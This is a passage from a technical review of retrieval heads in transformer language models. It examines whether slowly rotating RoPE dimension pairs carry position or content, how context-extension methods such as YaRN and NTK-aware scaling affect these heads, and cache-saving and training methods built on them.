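The rotation is small, which counts against the position account, at least on short texts. OLMo-2's eight slowest pairs, the 16 dimensions whose removal lowered recall to 0.885, turn by at most 2.4 degrees over 4,096 tokens. Over that range, the cosine term changes by less than 0.1%, and the sine term reaches about 4% of the most the pair can contribute. A head could extract a faint distance signal from these pairs, but that seems unlikely to be why recall depends on them.

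The needle test is a second reason for doubt. The needle's depth varies, so a head that attends to a fixed distance would usually miss the needle. Position could help a head choose between two matching passages, such as an old and a new version of a contract clause, but a needle test contains only one match.

### Evidence for the position account

Hong and colleagues offer the main evidence for the position account. They sampled token pairs with high attention in Llama-2-7B and in versions extended to longer contexts, and recorded which pair of dimensions contributed most to each attention score. In some heads, which they called "Positional Heads", slower-rotating pairs contributed most at longer distances. They concluded that slow dimensions are better at distinguishing distances.

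A head that matches purely on content would show the same correlation. Fast, medium and slow pairs can all support a match at short distances, but only slow pairs can at long distances. The pair that contributes most will therefore be a slower one at longer distances, even if the head doesn't use distance.

One of their checks even favours the content account. When they removed the rotation matrix and repeated the measurement, the plot barely changed at distances below 4,000 tokens, the length of text the model was trained on. If rotation produced the relationship between distance and dimension, removing it should have destroyed that relationship.

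Masking the heads with the strongest correlations shows that they matter for long texts in some models. In Llama-2 with SelfExtend, a method for handling longer inputs without further training, masking the top 5% lowered the score on HotpotQA texts above 8,000 tokens from 40.21 to 7.91, while masking random heads lowered it to 36.97. With CLEX, another extension method, masking the top 5% lowered the score on the same task less than masking random heads did (from 28.0 to 27.17, against 22.22). These experiments remove whole heads, so they can't show what the slow pairs inside them contribute.

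### Evidence for the content account

*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) uses precise definitions of the two kinds of behaviour. When the tokens of a text are shuffled, a positional head's attention stays at the same places, while a symbolic head's attention moves with the tokens. (Hong and colleagues' Positional Heads need not be positional in this sense.) An earlier study of trained models, *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025), scored the frequencies inside heads separately and found that relatively fast pairs of dimensions behave positionally and slower ones symbolically.

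Urrutia and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with one head per layer on two tasks. In the first, the model uses a number to determine how many places to jump back. In the second, it uses a letter to determine which earlier pair of letters to find. They proved that a purely positional head can't do the letter look-up and a purely symbolic head can't do the jump. A needle test is much closer to the letter task, since the question specifies what to find but not where.

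They also worked out how each mechanism weakens as texts get longer, using simple constructions with a single rotating pair. The measure is the gap between the highest attention score and the second highest. When the gap is zero, the head can't tell the right token from another. For a text of n tokens, the gap is at most

- 2π²/n² for the jump
- 1 − cos(ω − n·w) for the look-up

where w is the pair's frequency and ω is the angle between neighbouring letters when the whole alphabet is spaced evenly round a circle. With eight letters and the frequency they plot for the look-up (0.0027 radians per token), its bound is 0.26 at 16 tokens and 0.13 at 100. The jump's bound falls from 0.08 to 0.002. If the look-up pair doesn't rotate at all, its bound stays at 0.29 for any length.

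In this construction, rotation only interferes with a look-up, so a slow pair suits it. Real heads do better than the construction suggests. The look-up bound reaches zero at about 290 tokens, but the trained model still solved more than 90% of letter puzzles at 850 tokens, 53 times its training length. On the number puzzle, it barely generalized beyond its training length.

GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave similar results. At 100 tokens, all three had accuracy below 0.1 on a one-step number puzzle and above 0.65 on the letter version. This is weaker evidence because their developers haven't published how these models encode position, and counting back through dozens of tokens may be hard for them for other reasons.

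Evidence about previous-token heads fits the same division. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports that in two Pythia models and a Llama model, heads that attend to the previous token rely more on the directional part of the rotation, and that in Llama this signal is concentrated at high frequencies. It found no such pattern in three models without RoPE. An induction circuit would therefore use fast pairs in the previous-token head and slow pairs in the head that finds the match. Zeroing a retrieval head's slow pairs should break it whether it matches on recent text, as an induction head does, or on the question, so these experiments don't show which it does.

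### Stopping the rotation instead of zeroing

A better test of the two accounts removes the rotation from the slow pairs but keeps their contents. The model's performance should drop if the pairs carry position, but it should hold up, and might even improve on long texts, if they carry content.

Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch, with and without rotation in the slowest quarter of the pairs. Perplexity on held-out text from their Wiki dataset was 4.441 without that rotation and 4.463 with ordinary RoPE. Stopping the fastest quarter instead gave 4.459, and removing all rotation gave 4.859. On a second dataset, stopping the slowest quarter and using ordinary RoPE gave nearly the same perplexity (6.4422 and 6.4429). So the model doesn't need to rotate its slowest pairs, but there is only slight evidence that it does better without the rotation. They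 could test only at 8,000 tokens, where they expected the benefit to be small. A model trained this way might also learn to carry long-range position in its other pairs.

Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, stopped the rotation in already trained models, which rules out that kind of adjustment. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text 4,096 tokens long.

| Model | Base | All pairs rotate | Slowest 10% stopped | Slowest 25% stopped | Slowest 50% stopped |
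|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 500,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 84.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,000,000 | 6.22 | 6.22 | 6.22 | 7.46 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 2.54 | 2.58 | over 100 | over 100 |
| Gemma | 10,000 | 2.52 | 2.70 | 81.66 | over 100 |
| Phi-3 Small | 1,000,000 | 2.84 | 46.11 | 46.36 | over 100 |

Stopping the slowest quarter of rotary pairs from rotating did not hurt Llama-3 or Qwen3. Over 4,096 tokens, those pairs turn by at most 12 or 13 degrees in Llama-3 and about 7 degrees in Qwen3. In Llama-2 and Gemma, which use a base of 10,000, the fastest pair in that quarter turns by about 235 degrees, and stopping the quarter ruins both models.

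Phi-3 is the exception. Its slowest tenth of rotary pairs should turn by only about one degree, and it is hard to see how losing that rotation could raise perplexity from 2.84 to 46. Oka and colleagues suggest that Phi-3 uses these pairs differently because of its block-sparse attention, which alternates between dense and sparse patterns. Another possibility is that the intervention doesn't match that model's code.

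They conclude that the slowest dimensions are "only weakly utilized". This seems to contradict Bayram, who found that zeroing the slowest quarter of the dimensions in 30 of OLMo's heads removed 82% of recall. OLMo-2 and Llama-3 have the same rotary base, so the same share of their dimension pairs is slow. The two results are compatible if the models use the contents of those pairs but not their rotation, as the content account predicts.

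However, this comparison is between different models and different measures. Perplexity on a few thousand tokens of Wikipedia can barely change while a needle test fails, as happened with OLMo, whose perplexity rose 0.9%. None of these researchers has stopped the rotation in retrieval heads alone and then run a needle test. Bayram's set-up could be used for this with little change, by setting each slow pair's frequency to zero instead of its value. The experiment would be most informative with texts of 100,000 tokens or more, because at 4,096 tokens the slowest pairs barely rotate and stopping them changes almost nothing. A second version could rotate the slow pairs as if the needle were 50,000 tokens farther away, without changing the text. A head that uses those pairs for position should then attend to the wrong place, while one that uses them for content should still find the needle, as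 long as the extra rotation stays well under a quarter-turn.

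## What does extending the context window do to these heads?

Training on long texts is expensive, so developers usually train a model on short texts and extend its context window afterwards. This causes problems in the slow pairs, which retrieval heads depend on. In Llama-2, the slowest pair turns by at most 27 degrees over a training text of 4,096 tokens, but by about 180 degrees over 27,000 tokens, an angle it never reached in training. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) warn that running a model past its trained length can produce attention scores high enough to ruin the attention mechanism.

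The usual remedies all slow the rotation down, but they differ in which pairs they slow.

### Ways to slow the rotation

The speed of pair i is w_i = b^(−2i/d), and s is the new context length divided by the old one. Going from 4,000 to 80,000 tokens gives s = 20.

**Position interpolation** divides every position by s, so token 80,000 gets the rotation that token 4,000 used to have. This is the same as slowing every pair equally:

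w_i′ = w_i / s

Chen and colleagues extended Llama models to 32,768 tokens this way with no more than 1,000 steps of further training.

**NTK-aware scaling**, which a Reddit user called bloc97 proposed in 2023, raises the base instead. (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn.) The new base is

b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2))

The odd exponent makes sense once the new speeds are written out:

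w_i′ = b′^(−2i/d) = w_i · s^(−2i/(d−2))

For the fastest pair, i = 0 and the factor is 1, so it keeps its speed. For the slowest, 2i = d − 2 and the factor is 1/s, so it slows as much as it does under position interpolation. The other pairs fall in between. According to *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024), this method extends the context without further training.

**YaRN** divides the pairs into bands. It leaves the fast pairs alone, slows the slow ones by the full factor s, and blends the two treatments in the middle, as the survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) describes. As a formula,

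w_i′ = g_i · w_i + (1 − g_i) · w_i / s

where g_i depends on r_i, the number of full turns that pair i makes over the original training length. With YaRN's usual settings for Llama models, g_i is 1 above 32 turns, 0 below one turn, and (r_i − 1)/31 in between. In Llama-2 this leaves 21 pairs unchanged, blends 25 and fully slows 18. YaRN also multiplies the attention scores by a constant before the softmax, which makes the weights sharper.

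**Llama 3.1's scaling** has the same form with different settings. The original length is 8,192 tokens, s is 8, and blending applies to pairs that make between one and four turns over the original length. Of the model's 64 pairs, 29 keep their speed, 6 are blended and 29 turn eight times more slowly. This raises the number of pairs that make less than a quarter-turn over 100,000 tokens from 10 to 20.

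The table gives the angle per token, in radians, for a head with 128 dimensions, a base of 10,000 and s = 20. The NTK-aware base is 10,000 × 20^(128/126), or about 210,000.

| Pair | Original | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest (i = 0) | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle (i = 32) | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0022 | between 0.0005 and 0.01 |
| Slowest (i = 63) | 0.000115 | 0.0000058 | 0.0000058 | 0.0000058 |

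Over 80,000 tokens, every rotary dimension pair in the original model rotates by more than a quarter-turn. With position interpolation or YaRN, nine pairs stay within a quarter-turn, and with NTK-aware scaling, seven do.

Developers can also **train with a larger base**, either from the start, as with Llama 3's base of 500,000, or when they continue training on longer texts. They often raise the base above the value the NTK-aware formula gives. When Tencent extended the context window of its Hunyuan-A13B model from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, it raised the base from 500,000 to 2 million, according to *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*. The formula gives about 1 million.

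### The previous-token step

The fast-rotating dimension pairs in rotary position embeddings also matter for retrieval heads that work like induction heads, because the previous-token heads that mark each token with its predecessor appear to rely on them. Position interpolation should disturb these previous-token heads a great deal.

A previous-token head attends by distance alone. Its score for a token D places back is a function f(D), which peaks at D = 1. Position interpolation divides distances by s, so the score becomes f(D/s). With s = 20, the peak moves to 20 tokens back, and the tokens at 19 and 21 get almost the same score. The information the head writes at "Park" would then come from about 20 tokens earlier instead of from "Dolores", so an induction head would not find the word after "Dolores".

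Further training can move the peak back, but the sharpness is harder to recover. Suppose the head uses only the fastest pair. In the original model, the gap between the scores at distances one and two is 1 − cos(1), or 0.46, for vectors of length one. After interpolation, it is 1 − cos(0.05), or 0.00125. To restore the old gap, the query and the key would each have to become about 19 times longer in that pair. Using the other pairs would not help, because they turn even more slowly. Raising the base avoids this problem because it leaves the fastest pair unchanged.

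*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective* (2024) makes the related point that interpolation introduces rotation angles that did not occur in training. This is barely true for one pair alone. The fastest pair returns to within 0.02 radians of its starting point after 44 tokens, so very small angles did occur there in training. But small angles never occurred in all the pairs at once, except when a token attended to itself.

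This analysis would explain why position interpolation needs some further training and NTK-aware scaling can work without it. *YaRN* (2023) reports that position interpolation used a few billion tokens of further training. The difference could have other causes, though, because interpolation also changes every other head that uses the fast pairs. A direct test would score a model's previous-token heads before and after interpolation, with no training in between.

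Oka and colleagues studied heads that attend by relative position in a small model trained with a base of 512. When they doubled the base without retraining, the heads' attention patterns barely changed. They examined only 20 tokens of text, but that is enough to see a previous-token head.

### The same heads, with higher scores

Wu and colleagues' comparison of Llama-2-7B with its 80,000-token version suggests that retrieval heads survive both new data and a longer window, but it doesn't separate the effect of the rotation speeds from the effect of the data. *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (2024), the work behind the longer model, attributes its gains to careful handling of the training data.

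In the Hunyuan study, Tencent's researchers extended the model's context window by training it on 200 billion more tokens, three quarters of them from documents longer than 32,000 tokens. They compared the 30 highest-scoring retrieval heads at successive checkpoints.

| Interval (billions of tokens) | Heads in both top-30 lists | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 24 | 0.73 |
| 20 to 50 | 29 | 0.92 |
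| 50 to 100 | 28 | 0.92 |
| 100 to 150 | 28 | 0.88 |
| 150 to 200 | 28 | 0.89 |

Most of the heads stay on the list, which supports the conclusion that the original pretraining largely determines which heads retrieve. But each row compares only neighbouring checkpoints, and if no head that left the list ever came back, the first and last lists would share just 17 heads. The list changed most in the first interval, when the model was adapting to both the new base and the long documents. The researchers leave a study that varies the base to future work.

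Over the same period, the number of heads above the 0.1 threshold grew, and so did the average score of the heads that were above it from the start. Both measures correlated with the model's results on three long-context benchmarks after light fine-tuning (0.74 and 0.79 on average), and the researchers recommend them as a way to monitor training that takes little compute. The correlations rest on six checkpoints, and any two quantities that rise steadily through training would correlate.

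*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about using the heads as a monitor. The number of heads with a copy score above 0.1 rose from 10 to 13 or 14 and then levelled off, and the average score of the original ten also rose and levelled off. But the model's score on RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks, kept improving at 32,000 tokens. Extending the context window evidently improves something that the copy score doesn't measure, perhaps the steps before and after copying.

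*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) provides the cleanest test of whether the heads exist before extension, because it leaves the rotation unchanged. The team trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens in texts of 4,096 tokens, then on 8 billion tokens in texts of 262,144. They kept the number of parameters fixed and divided the attention layers into many narrow heads or a few wide ones. The table covers their models with 0.6 billion parameters and counts only the layers that can attend to the whole text. All counts are averages over three training runs.

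| Dimensions per head | Heads | Retrieval heads before extension | After | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| 512 | 24 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

The 64-fold extension added a few retrieval heads in some models, and only one head dropped off the list across all nine runs. For the "before" column, Tokui and colleagues rescaled the attention scores at test time, without training, so that the short-text models could handle long inputs.

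The experiment also shows that the number of retrieval heads is a poor measure of how well a model retrieves. After extension, models with 512-dimensional and 128-dimensional heads had about the same number of retrieval heads, but they averaged 41.2 and 31.3 on RULER. In larger models, with 3 billion parameters, the scores were 50.9 and 35.9. The smaller models varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 5.9 and 7.8, and the larger ones had one run each, but the models with wider heads scored higher at every text length. Wider heads have more room for matching. When Tokui and colleagues widened only the matching half of each head, the score rose from 31.3 to 37.8, while widening only the writing half left it unchanged.

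### What further training changes

If the heads already exist, further training must improve something else or make better use of them. Tokui and colleagues repeated the long-text training with the query, key, value and output matrices of every head frozen. Compared with the short-text model, the RULER score rose by 7.35 points with 512-dimensional heads and 3.97 with 256-dimensional heads, but barely changed with 128-dimensional heads (−0.01). Unfreezing the matrices added about two more points at every width.

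In the models with wide heads, most of the improvement came from parts outside the attention matrices, such as the MLPs and token embeddings. A frozen head can still attend differently because its queries and keys depend on the outputs of earlier layers. In models with 128-dimensional heads, like Llama, Qwen and OLMo, adapting the rest of the model gave no improvement on average, and the whole gain was the two points from unfreezing the heads.

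Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, tested whether synthetic training data can teach a model to use long texts as well as real data can. They extended the context windows of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, training only the attention heads. They raised Llama's RoPE base from 500,000 to about 6.3 million and set Mistral's to 59,300. Both values are higher than the NTK-aware formula gives (about 2 million and 41,000).

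The experiments used three tasks. In MDQA, one paragraph among many answers the question. MuSiQue requires chaining three facts, and the third task asks which documents support a given statement. Each task had several artificial versions, which differed in how natural the needles and the haystack were. The most artificial version replaced language with look-ups in dictionaries or lists of random strings. The table gives Llama-3's F1 scores.

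| Fine-tuning data | MDQA | MuSiQue | Supporting documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| random strings | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| best artificial version | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| real data | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

The best version of the artificial data differed by task, and realism did not predict which version would work best. On MDQA, the model fine-tuned on the most natural artificial data scored 0.31, lower than the model without fine-tuning.

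Retrieval heads predicted the results better. Models trained on the weaker artificial data tended to have fewer retrieval heads than models trained on real data, and most of those heads also appeared in the models trained on real data. The more closely a model's retrieval scores resembled those of the model trained on real data, the better it did on the task. Zhao and colleagues conclude that having the right heads is necessary but not sufficient, because some artificial data trained the same heads less effectively. Patching the heads that a weak model shared with a strong one improved the weak model.

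Each model used the same new base for all training data, so the differences between its runs come from the data. Pretraining seems to determine which heads can become strong retrieval heads, but later training data affects how strong they get.

### Head counts at different bases

A larger base might help retrieval heads form, because more pairs hold a match over long distances. It might also hinder them, if slowing so many pairs crowds out something the heads need. Bayram tested the second idea, which he calls prevention, by counting heads in four finished models.

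| Model | Base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |

The counts don't fall as the base rises, so they don't support prevention. They don't support the opposite idea either, because the two models with the same base differ by 40 heads, while the two Llamas, whose bases differ by a factor of 50, differ by only five. Bayram warns that no two of these models differ in their base alone, since data, tokenizer and architecture change too.

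His counts for OLMo-2 during training show that factors other than the base can change the number a lot. He ran the detector on 45 checkpoints of one training run, all with the same base. The count stayed near 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens, then rose to between 300 and 449, apart from a brief drop to 112. The finished model has 87. Either the last stages of training removed most of the heads, or the counts depend heavily on something in the test. Either way, the count varied far more at a constant base than it does between any models in the table.

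### Mistral's change of window and base

A change of base model also complicates Wu and colleagues' argument that long-context retrieval needs full attention. They compared two versions of Mistral-7B. Version 0.1, whose heads could attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, failed the needle test, while version 0.2, which has full attention, passes.

But Mistral AI's model card for v0.2 lists other changes besides the sliding window. The context grew from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the RoPE base rose from 10,000 to 1 million. Over 32,000 tokens, 18 of the dimension pairs that RoPE rotates stay within a quarter-turn at the new base, compared with none at the old one.

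The argument about v0.1 still holds, because a head can't copy directly from a token outside its window, whatever the base. But the comparison can't show that full attention alone would have made v0.2 pass. Testing that would require training a version with full attention and the old base.

The two versions of Wu and colleagues' paper also differ on which Mistral model Mixtral came from. The 2024 version gives v0.2, and the ICLR version gives v0.1. If the ICLR version is right, the close match between the retrieval scores of Mixtral and Mistral v0.2 suggests that v0.1 had the same heads, and that they remained after the rotary base, sliding window and context length all changed together.

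### Changing only the base

Oka and colleagues come closest to a controlled experiment. They trained small 16-layer models on the same Wikipedia data, varying only the base and the length of the training texts, and measured the models' perplexity on texts of various lengths. The table shows the results for models trained on 512-token texts.

| Base | At 512 tokens | At 1,512 tokens | At 3,512 tokens |
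|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 19.58 | 21.19 | 27.42 |
| 10,000 | 19.39 | 43.63 | over 100 |
| 500,000 | 19.35 | 40.39 | over 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.35 | 37.94 | over 100 |

They call this an interpolation–extrapolation trade-off. Interpolation here means working within the trained length, not position interpolation. A larger base helps slightly within the trained length, while a base equal to the trained length helps a lot beyond it. This contradicts the common belief that a large base by itself lets a model handle longer texts.

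Part of the small base's advantage comes from changing the base again at test time. Oka and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 1,024 tokens with a base of 1,024, and its perplexity at 2,048 tokens was 42.36. When they raised the base to 2,048 for the test, perplexity fell to 19.33. This adjustment is close to the NTK-aware rule, which roughly doubles the base when the length doubles. Without it, the small base had no lasting advantage. At 4,096 tokens its perplexity was over 100, compared with 57.83 for a model trained with a base of 10,000. In needle tests without the adjustment, the 1.2-billion-parameter models with either base found the needle in texts up to about 1,024 tokens and mostly failed beyond that.

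They also tracked which pair has the longest queries and keys, which they call the frequency band. It forms early in training, then stays put, and it sits at faster pairs when the base is larger. To explain its position, they look for the pair whose cosine varies most over a training text of L tokens. That pair turns by about 3.66 radians, or 0.58 of a full turn, which gives the index

j = (d/2) · log_b(L / 3.66)

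The formula works well when the base equals the training length, the only case in which it was compared with the small models. It does worse for larger bases. With a base of 1 million and 2,048-token texts, it predicts pair 29, but the measured band is at about pair 12. The band's position clearly depends on the base and the text length, but the explanation seems incomplete.

Extending the context window barely moves the band. It shifted from pair 53.5 to 51.9 when YaRN extended Llama-2, from 43.4 to 40.5 between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, and from 36.7 to 39.3 when the LongRoPE method extended Phi-3. After extension, the models keep using the same heads and seem to use much the same pairs.

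One of their results is hard to explain. Stopping the slowest tenth of the pairs from turning barely affected Llama-2, but it raised perplexity from 2.81 to 5.08 in the version that YaRN had extended to 64,000 tokens. YaRN had already made those pairs 16 times slower, so they turned by less than four degrees over the 4,096-token test, and stopping them should have mattered less than it did in the original Llama-2.

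Oka and colleagues didn't count retrieval heads, and no published experiment appears to have varied only the base and tracked these heads. Such an experiment could use small models, since Tokui and colleagues found retrieval heads in models with 0.6 billion parameters. But those models had only four to eight each, so gaining or losing one changes the count by at least an eighth, and each base would need several training runs. The experiment should also compare needle scores, because models with the same number of retrieval heads can perform very differently.

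### Models without slow rotation

Another approach removes the rotation that causes the problem. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* lists several such designs. Some rotate only part of each head's dimensions, some combine attention with and without rotation in one model, and one removes the position information after training. In a layer without rotation, a content match scores the same at any distance, and extending the context introduces no new angles.

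Tokui and colleagues' models, for example, use two kinds of layer. Three out of every four layers have ordinary RoPE and a sliding window of 512 tokens. In the fourth, heads can attend to the whole text, and only 64 of their dimensions rotate, with a base of 100. Even the slowest of those pairs makes a full turn every 544 tokens, so it goes through every angle several times during training on 4,096 tokens. This is why Tokui and colleagues could extend the context from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens without adjusting the base.

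These models offer evidence on whether retrieval heads use slowly rotating pairs for position or for content. The layers where Tokui and colleagues found retrieval heads have only fast pairs and still ones, so heads that needed slow rotation to measure long distances could not have formed there. The still dimensions are ideal for matching content. The fast pairs could in principle encode longer distances together, as the hands of a clock do, but that seems a difficult way to find a needle at an unpredictable depth.

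A layer without rotation can't contain a head that picks out the previous token by distance, so in a hybrid model of this kind, the previous-token marks used by the induction circuit must come from the layers with rotation. In Tokui and colleagues' models, the sliding-window layers are the likely source, since the previous token is always inside the window. An experimenter testing whether retrieval heads need the marks could start with those layers.

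## Does treating retrieval heads specially make models better or cheaper?

If a few heads do most of the copying from distant text, the other heads could ignore distant tokens, which would save memory and time. Strengthening the copying heads should also improve the model on long inputs. Researchers have tried both. Their results test the account of retrieval heads in a different way from masking, because the changed model still has to work.

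### A full cache for a quarter of the heads

The memory at stake is the KV cache. In Llama-2-7B, with its 32 layers of 32 heads, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers per token, at two bytes per number. One token therefore takes

32 × 32 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 524,288 bytes

and 100,000 tokens take about 52 GB, roughly four times as much as the model's parameters. Llama-3-8B needs a quarter of that, because four heads share each set of keys and values. Even so, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, put its cache for a million tokens at 137 GB or more, too much for one 80 GB graphics card.

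DuoAttention keeps the full cache only for retrieval heads. Every other head stores only the first 64 tokens and the latest 256, however long the text gets. Xiao and colleagues selected the retrieval heads using the learned gates described earlier, one per set of keys and values. They trained the gates on long texts, each with ten random 32-word passkeys hidden in it for the model to recite. They then kept the full cache for the quarter of Llama-2-7B's heads with the highest gate values, and for half of Llama-3-8B's shared key-value sets.

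For Llama-2-7B at 100,000 tokens, the share of the cache that remains is

0.25 + 0.75 × 320/100,000 ≈ 0.252

or about 13 GB. Counting the parameters, total memory falls from about 66 GB to 27 GB, a factor of 2.5. The largest saving that Xiao and colleagues measured was 2.55 times for Llama-2 and 1.67 times for Llama-3. Writing was up to 2.18 and 1.50 times faster, and reading the prompt up to 1.73 and 1.63 times faster. With the cache stored in 4-bit numbers as well, Llama-3-8B could hold 3.3 million tokens on a single card, 6.4 times as many as before. The number format contributes more to that than the heads do, since it shrinks the cache fourfold and dropping half the heads only halves it.

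Both models did about as well as before on needle tests. Results on LongBench, a set of 21 long-text tasks, were more mixed. The last column shows the best result from three rival methods that drop tokens from the cache, using the same memory budget.

| Model | Share of cache sets kept in full | Full cache | DuoAttention | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50% | 40.08 | 40.21 | 35.76 |
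| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 37.52 | 34.49 | 29.78 |

Xiao and colleagues describe the accuracy loss as minimal, which is true of Llama-3 but not of Llama-2, whose average score fell by 8%. Llama-2 lost much more on some tasks, falling from 33.95 to 25.49 on question answering over long English documents and from 42.10 to 33.10 on dialogue summarization. A quarter of the heads is enough to recite a passkey, but the rest evidently helped on other tasks by using distant text.

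The researchers also chose the shares of 25% and 50%, so these don't measure how many heads need distant text. Llama-3's share may be larger partly because its heads share keys and values in groups of four. As with RazorAttention, if one head in a group needs distant text, the method may have to keep the cache for all four.

### Picking tokens with sixteen numbers

In DuoAttention, each retrieval head still compares its query with every earlier key. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces that work with RTPurbo, which uses little compute to estimate which tokens matter, then computes exact attention only for those.

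They start from the argument that fast rotary pairs add little to a match over long distances, so a small subspace should be enough to find a match. The method learns a 16-dimensional summary of each query and key, taken before the rotation, rather than simply selecting the slow pairs.

1. Zhou and colleagues put the same passage at the start and the end of a long document and score each head by how much attention goes from the second copy to the first. In Qwen3-Coder-30B they keep the top 210 of 1,536 heads, which they call 15% (it is nearer 14%).
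2. The other heads see only the first four tokens and the latest 8,192.
3. The retrieval heads attend to everything while the model reads the prompt. While it writes, two small learned matrices compress the query and each key from 128 numbers to 16, and the dot product of the compressed vectors gives a rough score for each earlier token.
4. The head keeps the highest-scoring tokens that together account for 90% of the estimated attention weight. It then computes ordinary attention over those tokens, with all 128 dimensions and the rotation.

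Training has two stages of about 600 steps each. The first fits the small matrices to the original attention weights without changing the model. The second adjusts the model so that its predictions match the original model's.

The number of tokens in step 4 varies because a head's attention can be concentrated on a few tokens or spread over thousands. For one needle question, two tokens held 96.6% of a head's attention weight. For the word "Galápagos" in a long passage, about 8,000 tokens were needed to reach 90% of a head's attention weight. The table shows the loss from using a fixed limit. RazorAttention picks its heads by induction and echo scores and requires no training. Quest picks blocks of tokens in nearly all layers without sorting the heads into types.

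| Method | LongBench | RULER, 32,000 tokens | RULER, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 53.80 | 89.65 | 86.23 |
| RTPurbo | 54.24 | 90.0 | 85.49 |
| RTPurbo, always 4,096 tokens | 53.30 | 84.36 | 70.53 |
| RazorAttention, 15% of heads | 52.98 | 88.69 | 85.11 |
| Quest | 50.69 | 78.97 | 70.60 |

RTPurbo's scores nearly match those of full attention. RazorAttention's are within about a point of RTPurbo's, so on these tests most of the accuracy seems to come from treating retrieval heads separately from the others, which both methods do.

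Zhou and colleagues report speedups at a million tokens of 9.36 times for reading the prompt and 2.01 times for writing the output. They measured a single attention layer, so a whole model would gain less. The first speedup is also larger than the head split can explain. If 14% of heads still attend to the whole context, the work in an average layer can't fall by much more than a factor of seven. The measured layer may have had fewer retrieval heads than average, or some of the gain may come from faster code.

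The selector is also relevant to whether retrieval heads use their slow dimensions for position or content. It uses queries and keys from before the rotation, which carry no direct information about distance. Yet at 64,000 tokens, the tokens RTPurbo selected received over 93% of the attention weight on both reported tasks, a needle test and a harder look-up. This is good evidence that content mostly determines where these heads attend. It doesn't show that the 16 learned dimensions lie in the slow pairs, and Zhou and colleagues don't report checking this.

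Keeping 10% of heads instead of 15% lowered accuracy on a set of university-level maths questions from 88.2 to 79.3, but on a look-up task in long texts only from 98.8 to 97.4. Raising the share from 15% to 30% improved nothing. The maths prompts are under 300 tokens, but the model's reasoning on them averages about 10,000, longer than the 8,192-token window, so by the end most heads may no longer be able to see the question. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that masking retrieval heads damages step-by-step reasoning.

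Zhou and colleagues tested mainly Qwen3 models and warn that the split may work less well in models whose heads are less specialised.

### Training a model against a damaged copy of itself

Ma and Okazaki use retrieval heads to improve a model. Their method, RetMask, builds training data from the model's own failures.

1. They find the heads whose copy score passes a threshold, which gives 40 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 79 in Qwen3-8B.
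2. They make a damaged copy of the model by zeroing the part of the output matrix W_O that belongs to those heads.
3. They take about 290,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations and have both models answer each one.
4. They train the original model with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of one answer relative to another. The intact model's answer is the preferred one.

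The training texts are short, averaging 64 tokens in the instruction and 495 in Llama's answer, but the damaged model still fails on them. Asked to introduce the firm Chengdu Push Biotechnology, it shortened the name to "Chengdu" and got the address wrong. Retrieval heads evidently copy names over short distances too, which would explain how short texts can train them.

Ma and Okazaki tested the models on HELMET, a benchmark of long-context tasks. For the controls, they took the rejected answers from a smaller model, or from a copy with the same number of other heads masked. The table gives scores at the longest input each model can take.

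| Model and input length | Before training | Rejected answers from a smaller model | Other heads masked | Retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 128K | 46.40 | 47.53 | 47.19 | 48.68 |
| Qwen3-8B, 128K | 44.73 | 45.51 | 45.48 | 45.62 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, 64K | 25.00 | 22.02 | 23.18 | 25.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, 64K | 35.07 | 33.92 | 34.34 | 35.54 |

Llama gained 2.28 points, but the controls gained up to half of that, so at most about 1.5 points are specific to the choice of heads. Its largest relative gain was in writing answers with citations, where the score rose 70%, from 3.09 to 5.25, which is still very low. In Qwen3 the advantage over the controls nearly vanishes. Another control, which masked heads drawn at random from the whole model, scored 45.86 in one of Ma and Okazaki's tables, higher than RetMask. In another table its score is 45.37, and the seven task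 scores printed beside it average 44.89.

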